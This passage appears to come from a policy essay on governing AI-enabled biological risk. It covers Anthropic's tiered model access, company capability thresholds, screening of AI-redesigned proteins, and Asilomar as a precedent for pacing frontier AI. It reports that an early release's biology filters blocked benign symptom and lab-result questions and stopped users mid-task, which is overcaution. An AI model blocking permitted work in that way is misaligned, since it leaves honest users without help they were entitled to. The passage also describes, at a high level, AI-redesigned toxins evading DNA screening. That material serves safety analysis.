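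Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes two tiers of access to the same underlying model. Everyone can use Fable, which has strong biology safeguards, while organisations doing biomedical research can apply for Mythos, which has fewer.

The safeguards can hinder honest users. When Claude Fable 5 first came out, it passed almost all biology questions to a weaker model, according to Constantin (2026) in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*. The filters caught questions about symptoms and laboratory results, and stopped some users in the middle of a task. In August 2026 Anthropic rewrote the rules behind the filters and cut the number of diverted questions by about 85%.

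A cut this large shows that the company thought many of the original blocks were unnecessary, but not whether the new filters miss more dangerous requests. Outsiders can count false alarms from users' complaints, but a successful misuse may leave no public trace.

### Testing before release and company thresholds

Several AI companies test their models for dangerous biological abilities before release and promise stronger safeguards if a model crosses a threshold. Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons:

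- A model crosses the first if it could significantly help people with basic technical training to obtain and use known types of weapon capable of catastrophic harm.
- A model crosses the second if it could replace the scarce experts whom a well-funded team would need to develop a new weapon.

Anthropic first applied its stronger protections in May 2025, to Claude Opus 4, because it could no longer rule out that the model would help novices (Anthropic). It now treats its best models as having crossed the first threshold but not the second. The protections include filters that check conversations as they happen, rewards for people who report weaknesses, and measures against model theft. OpenAI has had a similar framework since December 2023. Fortune (2025) reported in June that OpenAI expected some of its next models to reach its "high" level of biological risk.

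Testing has been uneven across the industry. *Human uplift trials* (2025), the Future of Life Institute's comparison of seven AI companies, listed a trial with human participants for only one, Anthropic, whose groups had eight to ten people. The institute campaigns for stricter control of AI. Written tests are cheaper, but Hong's trial suggests they can greatly overstate how much a model helps a beginner.

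The thresholds leave a lot to the company's judgement. Mowshowitz, a writer who follows AI closely, agreed that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the second one but wanted to know what score would have changed the answer. He also doubted that the tests would catch a sudden jump in ability before release. MCNAIR, a group that reviewed the public evidence on Mythos 5.1, noted that Anthropic depends on exercises that take a lot of expert time and are difficult to repeat for every new model.

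A company can also revise its thresholds. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) includes a change to the company's threshold for new weapons. There may be good reasons for such a change, since the tests and the models are both new, but university researchers can't revise the definition of DGOF research that applies to their grants. California now requires large AI developers to publish their safety frameworks, which lets outsiders notice changes, but the companies still choose the thresholds.

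### Screening sequences designed with AI

Screening may miss a new design that doesn't closely match a known threat. Researchers led by Microsoft tested this by using AI to redesign proteins of concern, including known toxins, on a computer. They reported in *Science* in October 2025 that some screening software missed many of the redesigned versions. Before publishing, they worked with the software's developers on an update, which caught about 97% of the versions most likely to work.

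The team did not make any of the proteins, so nobody knows how many would have been toxic. *Science* let the researchers keep the most sensitive data with a nonprofit, IBBIS, which gives it to approved applicants. Governments failed to arrange this kind of restricted sharing for the H5N1 papers in 2012.

Anthropic tests whether its models could defeat screening. Mythos 5.1 met all the criteria for only one of ten target pathogens, but the company plans to drop the test because it doubts that the scores show whether a design would work.

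Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic both signed the June 2026 letter that asked Congress to make screening compulsory. A screening law would reduce the danger from their companies' products at little cost to the companies. That is a reason not to accept the law as a substitute for safeguards on the models, though it is not an argument against the law itself.

### How the older instruments would work

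| Instrument | Where it could work for AI | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary moratorium | Among the few companies that train the largest models | Competitors gain by refusing, and open models are already in use |
| Funding ban | University teams that build design models with grants | Private investors pay for the largest models |
| Project review | Before a team trains a model on dangerous data or releases it | Reviewers can't foresee everything a general model will be able to do |
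| Publication control | Models that a company keeps on its own computers | Nobody can recall an openly released model |
| Law | All developers and laboratories in a country | Models cross borders easily |
| Control of materials | Synthetic DNA, automated laboratories and the chips that train large models | Small models need few chips, and natural samples need no DNA order |

In March 2024 about 90 protein designers, later joined by many others, signed a voluntary agreement to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen orders. They did not pause their research. The promise was easy to make because most large suppliers already screened orders, and nobody checks whether the signatories keep it.

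A funding ban is much weaker for biology done with AI than for virology, where most laboratories depend on public grants. Losing federal life sciences money would hardly affect OpenAI and Anthropic. A ban could still influence the university teams that build many biological design models, but a milder condition might be enough for them. For example, funders could pay for an independent safety check and require it before a model is released.

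Only a handful of companies can afford to train the most capable general models, fewer than the number of laboratories that can do the ferret experiments. But once a developer releases an open model, anyone with suitable computers can run it. The unilateralist's curse therefore applies most strongly to the decision to release a model. If several developers have similar models, the most optimistic one decides whether the public gets access.

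Controlling publication works better for some AI models than it did for papers, because a company that hosts a model can close a user's account, tighten the filters or withdraw the model. The company loses that power if it publishes the model or someone steals it, so the safeguards should include security against theft.

Violations are easier to detect when a company hosts the model, because the company can examine suspicious conversations. It may then know more about a planned misuse than any biosafety committee would. When someone runs a private copy, the first visible sign may be an order for DNA or equipment, or there may be no sign. Governments therefore need controls on materials even if every large AI company behaves well.

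### Asilomar and the calls to slow frontier AI

Some people want to slow the development of the most capable AI in general, partly because of concern about biological weapons. They often cite restraints on biology as a precedent. In March 2023 an open letter from the Future of Life Institute asked AI laboratories to pause training the largest models for six months, but they did not. The letter gave gain-of-function research and human cloning as examples of technologies that society had already restrained.

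In 2026 the calls came from inside the AI industry. In July more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Amodei opposes a general pause, but in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, he proposed outside testing, government power to block risky training, and a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build the next one.

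Like the Berg letter of 1974, these calls come from people who do the work, are warning about it before a disaster, and have something to lose if others listen. Amodei's proposal also shares the most successful feature of the recombinant DNA halt, a short delay tied to an assessment. AI companies have borrowed the Asilomar principle of matching precautions to risk. For example, Anthropic modelled its "AI Safety Levels" on biosafety levels.

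The comparison is weaker on money and enforcement. The biologists of 1974 competed for discoveries but had few products to sell, and NIH could make their agreement a condition of its grants within two years. AI companies have investors and customers, and no funder has similar power over all of them. Looking back on Asilomar in *Nature* in 2008, Berg advised scientists in public institutions to work out rules with the public early, because it would be too late once company scientists dominated a field. The computer scientist Andrew Ng objected to the 2023 letter, arguing that no moratorium could stop every team unless governments stepped in. The employees and Amodei have in effect accepted that point by asking for government action.

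Safety questions would also be harder to settle. Biologists in the 1970s could test whether a weakened bacterium survived in the gut, and the result stayed valid. A safety test of one AI model provides little evidence about its successor a few months later. A single pause would therefore not be enough, and regulators would have to repeat the assessment for each much stronger model, as Amodei proposes.

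David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", in which established companies use rules to protect themselves from competitors. Sheila Jasanoff and her colleagues made a similar complaint about the scientists at Asilomar. The suspicion is reasonable in both cases, and it is a good reason to let people outside the companies set the thresholds and judge whether a model has crossed them, but it does not show that the danger is invented.
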